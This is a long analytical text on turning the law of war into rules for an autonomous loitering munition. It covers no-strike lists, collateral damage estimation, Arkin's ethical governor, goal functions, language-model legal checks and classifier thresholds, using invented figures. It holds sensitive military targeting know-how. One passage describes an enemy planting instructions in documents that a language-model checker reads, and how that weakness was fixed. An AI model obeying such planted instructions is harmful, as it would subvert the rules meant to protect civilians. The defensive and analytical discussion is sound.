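The no-strike list needs constant updating. A school that the enemy uses to store weapons can lose its protection. The command must then normally move it from the no-strike list to a target list before anyone attacks. This step is not required when troops are under fire from the site, or when intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent. Commands may add an unverified site to the no-strike list if waiting would put it at risk. Allied units without access to the database may receive changes by email, and according to the instruction, delay increases the risk of unintended harm.

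A no-strike list can include places that the law protects and places that a government wants to spare for political reasons. The Joint Chiefs keep it separate from the restricted target list, which contains lawful targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. Software that merged the two lists would either forbid attacks that the commander allows under those conditions or treat hospitals as targets that forces may attack with special permission.

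### Estimating the damage before a strike

The Joint Chiefs reduce collateral damage estimation to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect?
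5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

Measurement can help a great deal with the middle three. The last combines a standard (whether the harm is excessive) with a threshold that determines who decides.

To answer the second question, analysts use a collateral effects radius, the distance within which a weapon poses more than an accepted level of risk. They draw a circle of that radius around the target and look for protected objects inside. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise, they move to the next of five levels, which uses more detailed information and usually restricts the attacker's choice of weapon.

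| Level | What the analyst considers | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in American stocks | Under 10 per cent chance of seriously wounding an unprotected person |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | As for level 1 |
| 3 | A particular warhead and way of delivering it | As for level 1 |
| 4 | A particular warhead, normally set to explode underground or inside the target | Under 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings |
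| 5 | The number of civilians likely to be hurt | No more casualties than the cutoff value for the operation |

The first three levels are based on a person standing on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. This gives weapons testers something to measure, but it does not describe a child in a market.

The radius has to allow for inaccuracy as well as the explosion. The weapon may miss its aim point, and the estimate of the target's position may be wrong. For each error, analysts take the distance that covers 90 per cent of cases, then combine the two distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the distances are 6 m for the weapon and 8 m for the target's position, the total error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 m.

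At level 5, analysts start from tables of how many people occupy each 1,000 square feet of a type of building at different times of day. If the estimate exceeds the noncombatant casualty cutoff value, the target becomes "5-High" and the decision normally goes to a higher authority, but the strike can still go ahead. A strike below the cutoff can still be unlawful. Whether such a number can capture proportionality at all is a separate question. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' doctrine centre, likewise presents damage estimation as support for a decision and not as a restriction.

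The United States removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that such values force officials to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before a campaign begins. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process was rigorous and regularly updated. A commander's guidance may adequately replace the value for a human staff. But software that is supposed to refer difficult cases upwards needs a criterion for recognising them, so if the policy contains no number, a programmer may end up choosing one.

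The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the method assumes weapons work as designed and does not account for unpredictable passers-by, such as people in cars on a nearby road. It also leaves out secondary explosions, which matter a good deal for the patrol system because a missile launcher may be carrying a fuelled missile. Most important, the Joint Chiefs note in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, and a careful calculation of who lives nearby does not help if the supposed missile launcher is a crane.

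### Limits on area, time and target type

The patrol system's planners can limit only its area, time and type of target in advance. The time limit is the easiest to build because a munition can carry its own clock and disarm itself without a signal from anyone. The area limit requires the munition to determine its position, which an enemy can prevent by jamming satellite navigation. The requirement should therefore include a margin for error, so that a munition whose position could be wrong by 200 m turns back at least 200 m before the boundary.

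Limiting the type of target is much harder. The obvious method is to require a minimum confidence score from the classifier, but this threshold is useful only if testers have established how often the classifier is right at that score, in conditions like those of the mission. The score describes how well the picture fits what the model has learned, and Devitt (2023), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, explains why it can mislead. A sensor may report an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when it has detected cardboard cut-outs of wheels, placed there to fool it.

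### Advance control directives

Someone with authority has to choose these limits. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that a commander record them before a mission in an advance control directive. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write down which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. A commander would similarly decide in advance what a weapon may do while nobody can supervise it.

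The commander would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They could slow down events that happen too fast for people to follow, and speed up a surveillance mission that lasts for weeks. The commander would then sign a document covering the following matters:

- what the system can do, and its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
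- the missions it may carry out, and their limits
- the legal obligations and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- safety procedures, recovery of damaged equipment, and records for a later review

During the mission, the system would compare what its sensors found with the conditions in the directive. The commander who signed the directive would need detailed knowledge of the weapon. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should understand the main points and accept ultimate responsibility.

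For the patrol system, the commander might record that the classifier works only in daylight and that no launcher is worth a strike near a hospital. This record would help with the responsibility gap between engineers and commanders, because someone at the classifier firm would have to disclose the classifier's weakness at dusk before the commander signed it. Devitt argues that a commander given only part of the relevant information could not properly take responsibility, just as a patient cannot give valid consent if her doctors mislead her.

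Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that the medical precedent, advance care directives, often fails to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and real situations differ from those she imagined. Devitt replies that designers can limit an autonomous system's functions and that the system, unlike a person, will not change its mind about the agreement. This addresses disobedience, but the people who write a directive may still fail to foresee what happens, and a machine that follows an outdated directive exactly may do more harm than a nurse who notices that circumstances have changed. The proposal therefore suits narrow tasks in well-understood places better than a search of 400 square kilometres. Devitt also leaves the specific limits to each state and has not tested whether directives improve decisions.

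### The patrol system's requirements

The patrol system's orders set a distance of 500 m from hospitals, but engineers need to know when to measure it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff judge a moving target by its distance from protected objects at the moment of detonation, and allow analysts to draw circles around such objects along the target's likely route. Suppose that the munition cannot break off its attack in the last 20 seconds before impact. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could travel about 220 m in that time. Allowing another 30 m for errors in position, the munition should continue its attack past that point only if the launcher is at least 750 m from the hospital. This increases the area of the circle around the hospital from 0.8 to 1.8 square kilometres.

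The table gives a first version of the requirements. Its figures are invented, like the system.

| Rule | Source | Measurable quantity | Sensor needed | Action when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strike within 500 m of a hospital | Commander's order | At least 750 m from the outline of any listed hospital at the last point for breaking off | Navigation, rangefinder and current map | Break off |
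| A person approves each strike | Supplier's terms | An authentic approval for this vehicle, under 60 seconds old | Radio and clock | Wait, then disarm at the time limit |
| Attack only missile launchers | Commander's order and distinction | Classifier and seeker agree, each above a score that testers have validated | Camera and heat sensor | Send a picture to the operator, or hold fire |
| Stay in the search area | Commander's order | Estimated position is inside the boundary by more than the navigation error | Satellite navigation and a backup | Turn back, then disarm |
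| Stop after two hours | Commander's order | Under 120 minutes since take-off | Two independent clocks | Obey whichever clock runs out first |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | Humanitarian law | People and other vehicles within the warhead's effects radius | Wide-angle camera | Refer to the commander, or hold fire |

Filling in the table exposes a problem before anyone builds the munition. The requirement in the final row calls for a camera that can recognise people and buses, but the seeker recognises only launchers. To meet that requirement, the army must add such a camera, keep a person watching the area, or use the munition only where it has good reason to expect no civilians.

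The sources column shows whom the engineers must ask before they change a requirement. A commander can shorten the two hours but cannot waive the principle of distinction. Even allies sometimes disagree about a source. NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) calls for particular care near places on the no-strike list and, in the same paragraph, links the duty to minimise civilian harm to distinction. The United States entered a reservation because it derives that duty from proportionality. An engineer could build the same function under either reading, but American and other allied lawyers might later interpret it differently.

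"Disarm" also needs more detail than the table gives. A munition that breaks off its attack has to come down somewhere, so the planners must choose places where it can land or destroy itself safely. Some of the table's other responses to uncertainty have military drawbacks. Waiting for approval, for example, may let the launcher escape and fire at a city, so a commander rather than an engineer should approve those entries. Once everyone has agreed on the entries, programmers can write software that enforces them.

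### What the translation loses

The 500 m rule protects only hospitals marked on the map. If an aid organisation has opened an unmapped clinic in an empty farmhouse and a launcher stops beside it, the munition calculates that the nearest mapped hospital is 3 km away and detects no violation.

The clinic can be missing from the map for two reasons. First, the commander wrote "hospital", and if the programmer therefore searches the American database only for code 43410, the map will omit clinics even when analysts have recorded them. Searching for every medical code would fix this, and the commander would probably agree to it. Second, the database may not contain the clinic. When analysts have no target list or search area to guide them, the Joint Chiefs tell them to record protected sites in the capital first, then in cities by size, and in places of fewer than 20,000 people last, so a clinic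 in a farmhouse could go unrecorded for a long time.

American planners should use images no more than 90 days old, but even these could predate a clinic that opened last month. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 version of the instruction allowed images up to 180 days old if nothing suggested that the area had changed. The 2015 version requires a commander or a formal representative to grant that extension. Analysts must also look for buildings that are not on the list, and may disregard only those that are clearly uninhabitable, such as animal pens. They can do this thoroughly around one compound, but probably not across the patrol system's whole search area.

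The army could put a provisional circle on the map whenever a report mentions a medical site. Even ten false reports would close at most 18 square kilometres, about 4 per cent of the search area. But an enemy that learned of the practice could spread rumours of clinics where it parks its launchers. Someone would have to check the reports quickly and decide how long an unconfirmed circle stays on the map.

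The rule can also be too strict. Striking a launcher 490 m from a hospital, behind a hill and on an empty road, might not endanger patients, yet the munition must not attack it. The other requirements have similar gaps. An approval message proves that someone authorised the strike, but not that they understood the situation. The two-hour limit reflects how long the planners expect their information to stay accurate, but a wedding party can arrive on the road after 20 minutes.

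Engineers can limit some of this damage by recording each number's purpose beside it. If they noted in the table that the 500 m was there to keep patients clear of the explosion, a technician fitting a larger warhead would know to ask whether the distance was still enough.

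## Programs that check an action against rules before it is taken

Once the army has agreed on requirements for the patrol system, programmers can put a check between the software that proposes a strike and the hardware that carries it out. The check compares each proposed strike with a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Designers disagree about how many rules the check should contain, how to write them, and what should happen when the rules don't clearly settle a case.

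### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech built the best-known prototype with money from the US Army. They called it an "ethical governor", after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*). When a robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack, the governor checks the proposal against rules before the robot fires.

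Each rule is a database record. It is either a prohibition, which describes when the robot must not use lethal force, or an obligation, which describes when it must. The record also contains the rule's origin, an explanation that people can read, and a logical condition that the program can test. For example, one prohibition applies if the sensors have identified a target with enough certainty and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

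The governor stores the law of war separately from the rules of engagement. Staff can replace the rules of engagement for each mission, but changing the stored law of war requires two-key permission. Each rule's record has a field that switches the rule on or off and can mark an operator's override. An army that wants its commander's rules to bind the operator would have to restrict who can change that field.

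When the control software proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It then works through these steps, slightly simplified here:

```
if the target's identity is too uncertain:
    hold fire and try to learn more
if any active prohibition applies:
    hold fire and report which one
if no active obligation applies:
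    hold fire and continue the mission
for each weapon, starting with the most effective:
    for each release position that would destroy the target:
        discard it if the strike would break a prohibition
        otherwise estimate the collateral damage
    if the least harmful position is acceptable for this target:
        attack from that position and stop
hold fire
```

The robot therefore needs a positive reason to fire as well as the absence of any objection. The prototype uses a table of four levels of collateral damage and five levels of military necessity to decide whether the damage is acceptable. A target at the lowest level of necessity justifies no collateral damage, and one at the highest justifies even "high" damage. Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical.

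The search has an easily corrected flaw. It stops at the first weapon with an acceptable release position, so it finds the least harmful way to use that weapon without checking whether a smaller one would do less harm. It could select a large bomb that causes "low" damage over a missile that causes none, even though the rule on precautions requires the attacker to consider the missile.

### The governor on patrol

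Suppose the patrol system's munition is following a launcher that is driving at 40 km/h straight towards a mapped hospital 900 m away. The classifier and the seeker both identify the target as a launcher, the operator approved the strike 20 seconds ago, and the munition is within its permitted area and time. None of the prohibitions applies, and the commander's order to attack missile launchers creates the obligation to strike.

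The governor then begins its search. The munition has only one warhead, so it can vary little except the moment it commits to the attack, 20 seconds before impact.

| The munition commits | Launcher's distance from the hospital | People near the point of impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 900 m | Two, outside a farmhouse | Possible, but not the least harmful |
| In 10 seconds | 790 m | None | Chosen |
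| In 20 seconds | 680 m | None | Discarded, because the minimum is 750 m |

The governor would have held fire at the second step if the link had failed before the operator's approval arrived. But it would have approved an attack on a crane that the classifier and the seeker had both mislabelled as a launcher, because it relies only on the labels it receives.

Arkin and colleagues tested their prototype in a simulator on a drone carrying Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. They set the control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent one. They describe two scenarios in detail:

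- Enemy soldiers gather for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.
- An enemy convoy stops between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release position that spares both buildings, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

These runs showed, in prepared situations, that the program applied its rules as the programmers intended. They did not test whether a real drone could recognise a funeral or count the people in a taxi. Arkin and colleagues list accurate target identification as a major assumption, and they invented the weapons' effects as well as the damage table.

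### Blocking only the clearest violations

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, two Australian researchers, think the governor attempts too much. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call it "maximally just" because it tries to work out everything that is ethically permissible, including what is proportionate. They propose a "minimally just" weapon that recognises a few things it must never attack. People choose the target as they do now, and the weapon aborts the strike if it unexpectedly finds one of the following:

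- a protected symbol, such as a red cross
- a protected place whose location is in its memory
- a sign of surrender, such as a special beacon
- fighters who can no longer fight, for instance because they are wounded

They accept that some of these are much harder to recognise than others. In *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the argument, Scholz and Galliott call the check an "elementary suppressor" whose constraints programmers may write directly into the code.

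The strongest reason for this minimal design is that the check can never start an attack. It may block a strike on a barn that it mistakes for a hospital, but if it fails to recognize a real hospital, the result is no worse than if the weapon had no check. A maximal design, in which the program also decides when force is obligatory, could introduce fatal errors of its own. Galliott and Scholz therefore consider the minimal design a moral duty and the maximal one optional at best.

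The philosopher Don Howard's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* (2023) applies a similar idea to the American air strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. Howard suggests that a drone could carry the coordinates of protected places and also refuse to fire at anything displaying a red cross or red crescent. The strike happened at night, when a painted emblem may be hard to see, so the coordinates would probably have been more reliable.

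Surrender is harder than either. Robert Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* examines whether armies may use autonomous weapons that cannot reliably recognise it, and connects the answer to whether we should regard such a machine as a weapon or as a platform that carries weapons. We expect a gun crew to accept a surrender, but we don't expect this of a shell in flight. A munition that circles for two hours before selecting its target does some of the crew's work, so it seems reasonable to expect more of it than of a shell.

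A minimal check would make the patrol system respond to only a small part of the law. Most civilians display no emblem, and neither does a bus. The check would also leave out the supplier's demand for approval and the two-hour limit unless programmers added them.

### Three obstacles to following the law

Kevin Schieman, a philosopher at West Point, argues that people follow laws without noticing and so underestimate how hard it is. Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* (2024) identifies three obstacles for a machine.

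Rules vary in how specific they are. The household rule "if the dishwasher is empty, rinse your dish and put it in" specifies a condition and an action, much like a line of code. A duty to treat people with respect covers countless situations and specifies no particular action. Laws can fall anywhere in this range, and they may permit actions as well as require or forbid them.

**Some rules use words with no fixed meaning.** Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. This could restrict an attacker severely or hardly at all, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman compares this with telling a child not to hit people. A parent means something closer to "don't hit people unless they are hurting you", and even that leaves out a good deal.

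Almost any fact may matter to whether an action breaks a rule. A treaty of 1907 forbids killing an enemy "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual took this to forbid assassination and putting a price on an enemy's head, a reading nobody could work out from the sentence alone. In Schieman's other example, from counter-insurgency, the red cross protects marked medical vehicles, but rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles even when these seemed to be helping the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. To judge whether that is right, a soldier has to know the purpose of the emblem, local enemy tactics and what this particular vehicle is doing. A program that checked only for the emblem would allow the attack without taking these facts into account.

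### Rules with exceptions and priorities

Programmers can use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to represent different kinds of rules. If O(A) means that A is obligatory, then A is forbidden when O(not A) holds and permitted when it does not. Standard deontic logic treats anything obligatory as permitted, so conflicting orders produce a contradiction. If a launcher parks beside a hospital, for example, one order makes attacking the launcher obligatory and another forbids it. The attack is then both permitted and forbidden, and in ordinary logic any conclusion follows from that contradiction.

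Later systems avoid this by letting one rule defeat another. The patrol system might contain these four:

1. If the target is a missile launcher, attack it. (Commander)
2. If the target is within 500 m of a hospital, do not attack it. (Commander)
3. Do not attack a hospital. (Law)
4. If the enemy uses a hospital for attacks and ignores a warning, rule 3 does not protect it. (Law)

Rule 2 has priority over rule 1, so the munition spares a launcher near a hospital. Rule 4 is an exception to rule 3 but not to rule 2, so if the enemy fires from the hospital, the law may allow an attack that the commander's order still forbids. Programmers can encode the general principle that a lower authority may add prohibitions but may not remove those set by a higher one. A commander can then be stricter than the law but never more lenient. A supplier is not in the chain of command, so the contract has to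 specify where it ranks among these authorities.

Arkin and colleagues' design allows for deontic logic, but their prototype uses simpler logic and resolves every conflict by letting prohibitions win. That works as long as holding fire breaks no rule, as with the simulated drone, which could always return to its mission. But the patrol system's munition could reach its two-hour limit above a village, low on fuel, when the rules forbid it to stay in the air, attack, or come down among houses. Every available action would then break a rule, so the programmers need to rank the violations, and the commander should approve the ranking before take-off.

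*Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) discusses an older version of the idea, the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that we have duties, such as not harming others, which bind us unless a stronger duty overrides them. Someone still has to decide which duty is stronger. Bellaby observes that Kant's ethics, utilitarianism and just war theory would lead to very different programs, and doubts that even the law derived from just war theory is detailed enough to settle the matter.

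### Goal functions set by political authorities

A designer can also replace the ranking with numbers. In *Governing ethical and effective behaviour intelligent systems* (2019), Elands, Huizing and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, propose a framework in which political authorities write a goal function and later revise it based on the results. This function gives each possible outcome a score, and the machine chooses the action with the best expected score. The researchers present the framework as a form of meaningful human control. They hold that decisions about who lives and dies must always remain under human control, and add that armed forces sometimes find such control difficult even today.

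For the patrol system, a ministry might choose this invented function:

score = 10 × (probability of destroying the launcher) − 25 × (expected civilian casualties)

If the probability is 0.8, the first term is 8. Attacking while two people stand outside the farmhouse, with 0.4 expected casualties, scores 8 − 10 = −2, so the munition holds fire. Attacking ten seconds later, with 0.02 expected casualties, scores 7.5. At this probability, the munition attacks only if expected casualties are below 0.32. If a review later finds that too many civilians have died, the ministry can raise the casualty weight from 25 to 50, which halves that limit to 0.16.

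The number shows who decided how much risk civilians should bear, and legislators can debate it in public. But if the ministry valued the launcher at 100 instead of 10, the munition would strike with up to 3.2 expected casualties, and a high enough value would outweigh any number of deaths. A ministry that wants absolute limits has to add prohibitions that no score can override.

Revising the function matters because nobody can foresee all its effects. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, warn that serious disadvantages of military AI can be hard to predict. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024), in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, propose a feedback loop that runs from governance to operation. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) describes regulating AI in general as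 a control problem, in which monitoring provides measurements and institutions make corrections.

A ministry may need months to find out who died in a strike, and sometimes never does, whereas a thermostat can measure the temperature within seconds. Until the ministry finds out, it may be correcting the function with figures from the same sensors that produced the original error. A correction also does nothing for the people already harmed. Feedback therefore works better for frequent, minor errors than for rare disasters.

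### Language models as readers of the law

A language model can process rules of engagement as a lawyer wrote them, along with a description of the scene, and return a verdict on the proposed action with the passage it is based on. Nobody has to turn a word like "reasonable" into a number first. The model can also use facts that no programmer anticipated, as long as they are in the description.

Schieman doubted that systems trained on data could do this. Such a system might learn something that closely resembles the ban on targeting civilians without learning the ban itself, and it might fail in situations unlike its training examples. Language models have become far better at unfamiliar tasks since then, so the second doubt is now much weaker. The first doubt is still reasonable, because a model may quote the right rule without using it to reach its verdict. Testers can check this as they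 would for a munition, by changing the distance in the commander's order and seeing whether the verdict changes.

There is little direct evidence on how accurately language models apply the law of war to a scene. Choosing the right rule in a multiple-choice test, as Johns and colleagues asked models to do, is easier than deciding whether a particular strike breaks it. The closest figures from 2026 concern public-sector advice. Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino of Flinders University built a layer of ordinary software around a model. It selects the relevant policy, admits only approved sources, demands citations, and declines risky questions or sends them to a person. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, summarise this study and an earlier one:

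| | Earlier study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten, from five vendors | Four leading models |
| Effect of the layer | Every model became more accurate about what to refuse | Every model improved |
| Other result | The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates fell from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points | Citations and approved sources accounted for 39 to 97 per cent of the effect |

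In the earlier study, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was more accurate about refusals with the layer than any of the leading models were without it. This is encouraging for weapons, because a munition that has lost its communications link can use only a model small enough to carry on board. But language models wrote and checked the questions in that study, and neither study measured decisions to attack. Kereopa-Yorke and Praino recommend their layer only for answering single questions, not for highly autonomous systems.

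### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a system that combines fixed rules with the interpretation of ordinary language. They intend it for any AI agent, from payment software to military drones.

An armed force would first register each machine and name the officer accountable for it. Planners would then write a mission plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with rules that a computer can test. A program attached to the machine, the "legal interlock", would check each act against these rules and return one of four verdicts:

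- allow
- deny
- escalate, which asks a named person to decide
- forward, which passes the question to a central system

The new idea here is that a rule need not express the meaning of the sentence it is paired with. Blycha and colleagues imagine an agent that buys cinema tickets and must act "as a good agent". Without defining that phrase in code, the paired rule requires the agent to ask for instructions five times a day and to buy nothing if nobody answers. Drafters can also appoint an evaluator, either a person or a language model, to compare each act with the original sentence. A machine-learning component may block an act or refer it to a person, but may never turn a denial into permission.

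For the patrol system, planners might pair "take all reasonable precautions" with a rule that the munition must send the operator a wide picture of the target and hold fire until she answers. Another kind of rule could require approval from both a commander and a legal officer. The AI company's terms could go into a shared contract whose rules run on both organisations' systems, so that software would enforce the requirement for human approval, which is now only written down.

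Pairing a sentence with a rule avoids the problem of translating it, but the rule may be a poor substitute for the sentence. If the operator glances at the picture and approves, the rule is met whether or not the precautions were reasonable. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the system would record a thoughtless approval but not prevent it. They also leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer.

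The AULA paper's military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone that loses contact in the mountains. An onboard chip blocks any manoeuvre outside the plan, and the drone's authority to act expires at limits set before launch. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons for another paper. Simulations comparing the harm that AI agents cause with and without AULA are running on a supercomputer but have produced no results yet. The claim that the design prevents certain failures still needs a formal specification and proof.

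The table compares how far each design overcomes Schieman's obstacles.

| Design | Rules of different kinds | Words without a fixed meaning | Almost any fact may matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Partly: each rule must become a logical condition | No: programmers fix the meaning in advance | No: it uses only the statements it can generate from its data |
| Minimal check | Avoids this by using only concrete prohibitions | Mostly avoids this, except for surrender | Leaves this to the people who choose the target |
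| Deontic logic with priorities | Yes | No | Partly: it handles exceptions that someone wrote down |
| Goal function | Partly: each rule becomes a cost or a benefit | No: a number replaces the word | No: it considers only the quantities in the function |
| Language model | Yes | Largely, though a court may read the word differently | Partly: it can use any fact it receives |
| AULA | Yes | Partly: an evaluator can apply the original sentence | Partly: it can refer the case to a person |

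Language models deal with the second and third obstacles best, but their verdicts are the hardest to predict. A system can use their strengths with limited drawbacks by letting a model veto strikes that the fixed rules allow, but never approve strikes that the rules forbid. The model would still refuse some strikes needlessly, and no design can account for a clinic that nobody has reported.

### When no rule fits

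Designers must also decide what happens in situations their rules do not cover. Suppose the munition finds a vehicle that is certainly military but is not a launcher. The governor holds fire because no obligation applies. A minimal check would let a strike proceed because it blocks only what is on its list, on the assumption that a person had a good reason to choose the target. A goal function scores any outcome, including those its authors never considered, and gives no sign that an outcome is one of these. AULA refers an act to a person if it falls outside the machine's recorded authority or is hard to classify.

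Holding fire by default offers less protection than it seems to if the planners have left out a prohibition. Suppose a civilian recovery lorry is towing a broken-down launcher, and the planners wrote no rule about civilian drivers. The obligation to attack launchers applies and no prohibition does, so the governor starts searching for a release position. The lorry driver's life then depends on the estimate of collateral damage. Narrower obligations reduce this danger. An order to attack launchers "that are moving under their own power or preparing to fire" would make the governor hold fire here, but it would also spare a launcher that soldiers had parked for the night.

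A reference to a person helps only if that person can answer. Otherwise the outcome depends on the munition's default for a lost link.

### When the enemy learns the rules

An enemy who knows which conditions block a strike can try to create them. A launcher crew that learns of the hospital rule can park within 750 m of a hospital, where the munition will not attack. This gives the crew more protection than the law does, because a launcher near a hospital is still a military objective and a carefully planned strike on it might be lawful. Likewise, an enemy who learns that the munition waits for approval can use a radio jammer to protect every launcher within the jammer's range.

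Galliott and Scholz discuss an enemy who paints a red cross on a military vehicle. This is perfidy, a war crime in which a fighter abuses the enemy's respect for legal protection. They do not expect everyone to obey the law, so they suggest checking suspicious emblems with the Red Cross and watching for new ones over a wide area. In their design, the weapon reacts only to emblems that the planners did not expect. If the planners have established that an emblem is false, they can approve the target anyway, and the weapon records what happened. People therefore still decide whether an emblem is false, and they may be wrong.

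An enemy might also alter a real emblem so that a machine fails to recognise it. In an experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, researchers added marks resembling wear to a stop sign, and an image classifier identified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign every time. A second team used software that first locates the sign in the whole scene, and this software recognised the stop sign every time. The second test was closer to real conditions, but both date from 2018 or earlier and used road signs. Galliott and Scholz add that planners should have excluded a hospital as a target long before a weapon looks for its emblem. They propose publishing the software and images so that others could find and fix weaknesses, but enemies could also use them for practice.

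An enemy could also attack a program that uses a language model by planting instructions in a document the model reads, for example telling it to treat a certain road as closed to strikes. Blycha and colleagues report that one version of the Flinders software was more vulnerable to planted instructions than a model that looked up documents without the software, because the software presented every source on its approved list as authoritative. Adding an integrity check and an extra field in the model's response removed the weakness in the affected cases.

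The army can gain some protection by publishing that it spares hospitals but keeping the exact distance secret, although an enemy crew may work out the distance by watching which launchers survive. The army can also make a blocked strike less useful to the enemy by having the munition report a launcher's position whenever it holds fire near a hospital. The commander can then watch the launcher, strike when it leaves, or send soldiers.

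## Why distinction and proportionality resist encoding

A munition can measure how far a launcher is from a hospital, but not whether a man standing by the road is a civilian, or whether killing him along with the launcher's crew would be excessive. Whether he is a civilian usually has a definite answer, although sensors may not be able to find it. Judging whether his death would be excessive is harder, because people can agree on every fact about a strike and still disagree.

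### What a camera records and what the law asks

Attackers may aim at members of the enemy's armed forces, fighters in organised armed groups, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. Attackers may not aim at anyone else, or at a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. These categories depend on people's roles, actions and intentions, while a camera records clothing, posture and objects.

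| What the camera records | What it may mean | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A man carrying a rifle | He is a fighter, or a farmer guarding sheep | Whether he belongs to an armed group |
| A woman loading boxes onto a lorry | She is at work, or supplying a battle | What the boxes contain and where they are going |
| A soldier with raised arms | He is surrendering, or signalling to his unit | What he intends |
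| A soldier lying still | He is hiding, or too badly wounded to fight | Whether he can still fight |

Uniforms help distinguish fighters from civilians, but many fighters do not wear them. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on military decisions, points out that insurgents may include armed children and old people, who do not fit the usual picture of a threat.

Whether a person is a lawful target can also change within hours. A civilian who fires a mortar in the morning is a lawful target while he does it, but he generally regains his protection when he stops. Lawyers disagree about exactly when participation in hostilities begins and ends. Software that labeled him a target in the morning and still used that label in the afternoon could direct an attack at a protected person.

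Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether the person is one. Like the presumption about houses and schools in the mines protocol, this presumption doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, so somebody has to choose a cutoff for a classifier's score.

### A town with twenty fighters

Suppose that 20 of a town's 1,000 residents are fighters, and that a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians. These figures are invented.

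Suppose a classifier screens 20 fighters and 980 civilians, and classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It flags 19 of the fighters but also 49 of the civilians, so only 28 per cent of the 68 people it flags are fighters. An officer who hears that the classifier is "95 per cent accurate" may assume that a flagged person is almost certainly a fighter, when the odds are more than two to one against it.

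Where civilians vastly outnumber fighters, a classifier that wrongly flags a small share of civilians can flag more civilians than fighters. In a barracks with 900 fighters and 100 civilians, however, a classifier that flags 95 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians would flag 855 fighters and 5 civilians, so over 99 per cent of the people flagged would be fighters. A commander can therefore learn little from a manufacturer's accuracy figure until someone estimates what share of the people are fighters in the place where the army will use the product.

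The army can require a higher score before the software flags anyone. The table shows the effect in the town, assuming the scores of fighters and civilians form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0 | 147 | 12 per cent |
| Original | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28 per cent |
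| High | 17 | 3 | 10 | 63 per cent |
| Very high | 12 | 8 | 1 | 92 per cent |

Each step down in the threshold adds a smaller proportion of fighters to the list. Going from "very high" to "high" adds five fighters and nine civilians, while going from "original" to "low" adds one fighter and 98 civilians. The proportion of fighters on the whole list obscures this decline because it includes the people already listed, who are much more likely to be fighters than those added.

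A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes have different causes from the first's. An independent test of the same quality, applied to the 68 flagged people, would still flag about 18 fighters and two or three civilians. An analyst who reads only the classifier's summary is not an independent check.

### Who sets the threshold

No row of the table is correct on technical grounds. An engineer told to minimise total mistakes would choose the "very high" threshold, which produces nine. An engineer told to miss no more than one fighter in 20 would choose the original threshold and flag 49 civilians. Both could be following their instructions competently, although neither instruction refers to the law.

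The choice determines how much doubt about a person's status is allowed before that person must be presumed a civilian. It also divides the risk between people, since the eight fighters missed at the strictest setting may go on to kill soldiers or other civilians. A commander with a legal adviser should make the choice, using figures for the place where the system will operate. Otherwise, whoever sets the software's default will make it, and that may well be an engineer.

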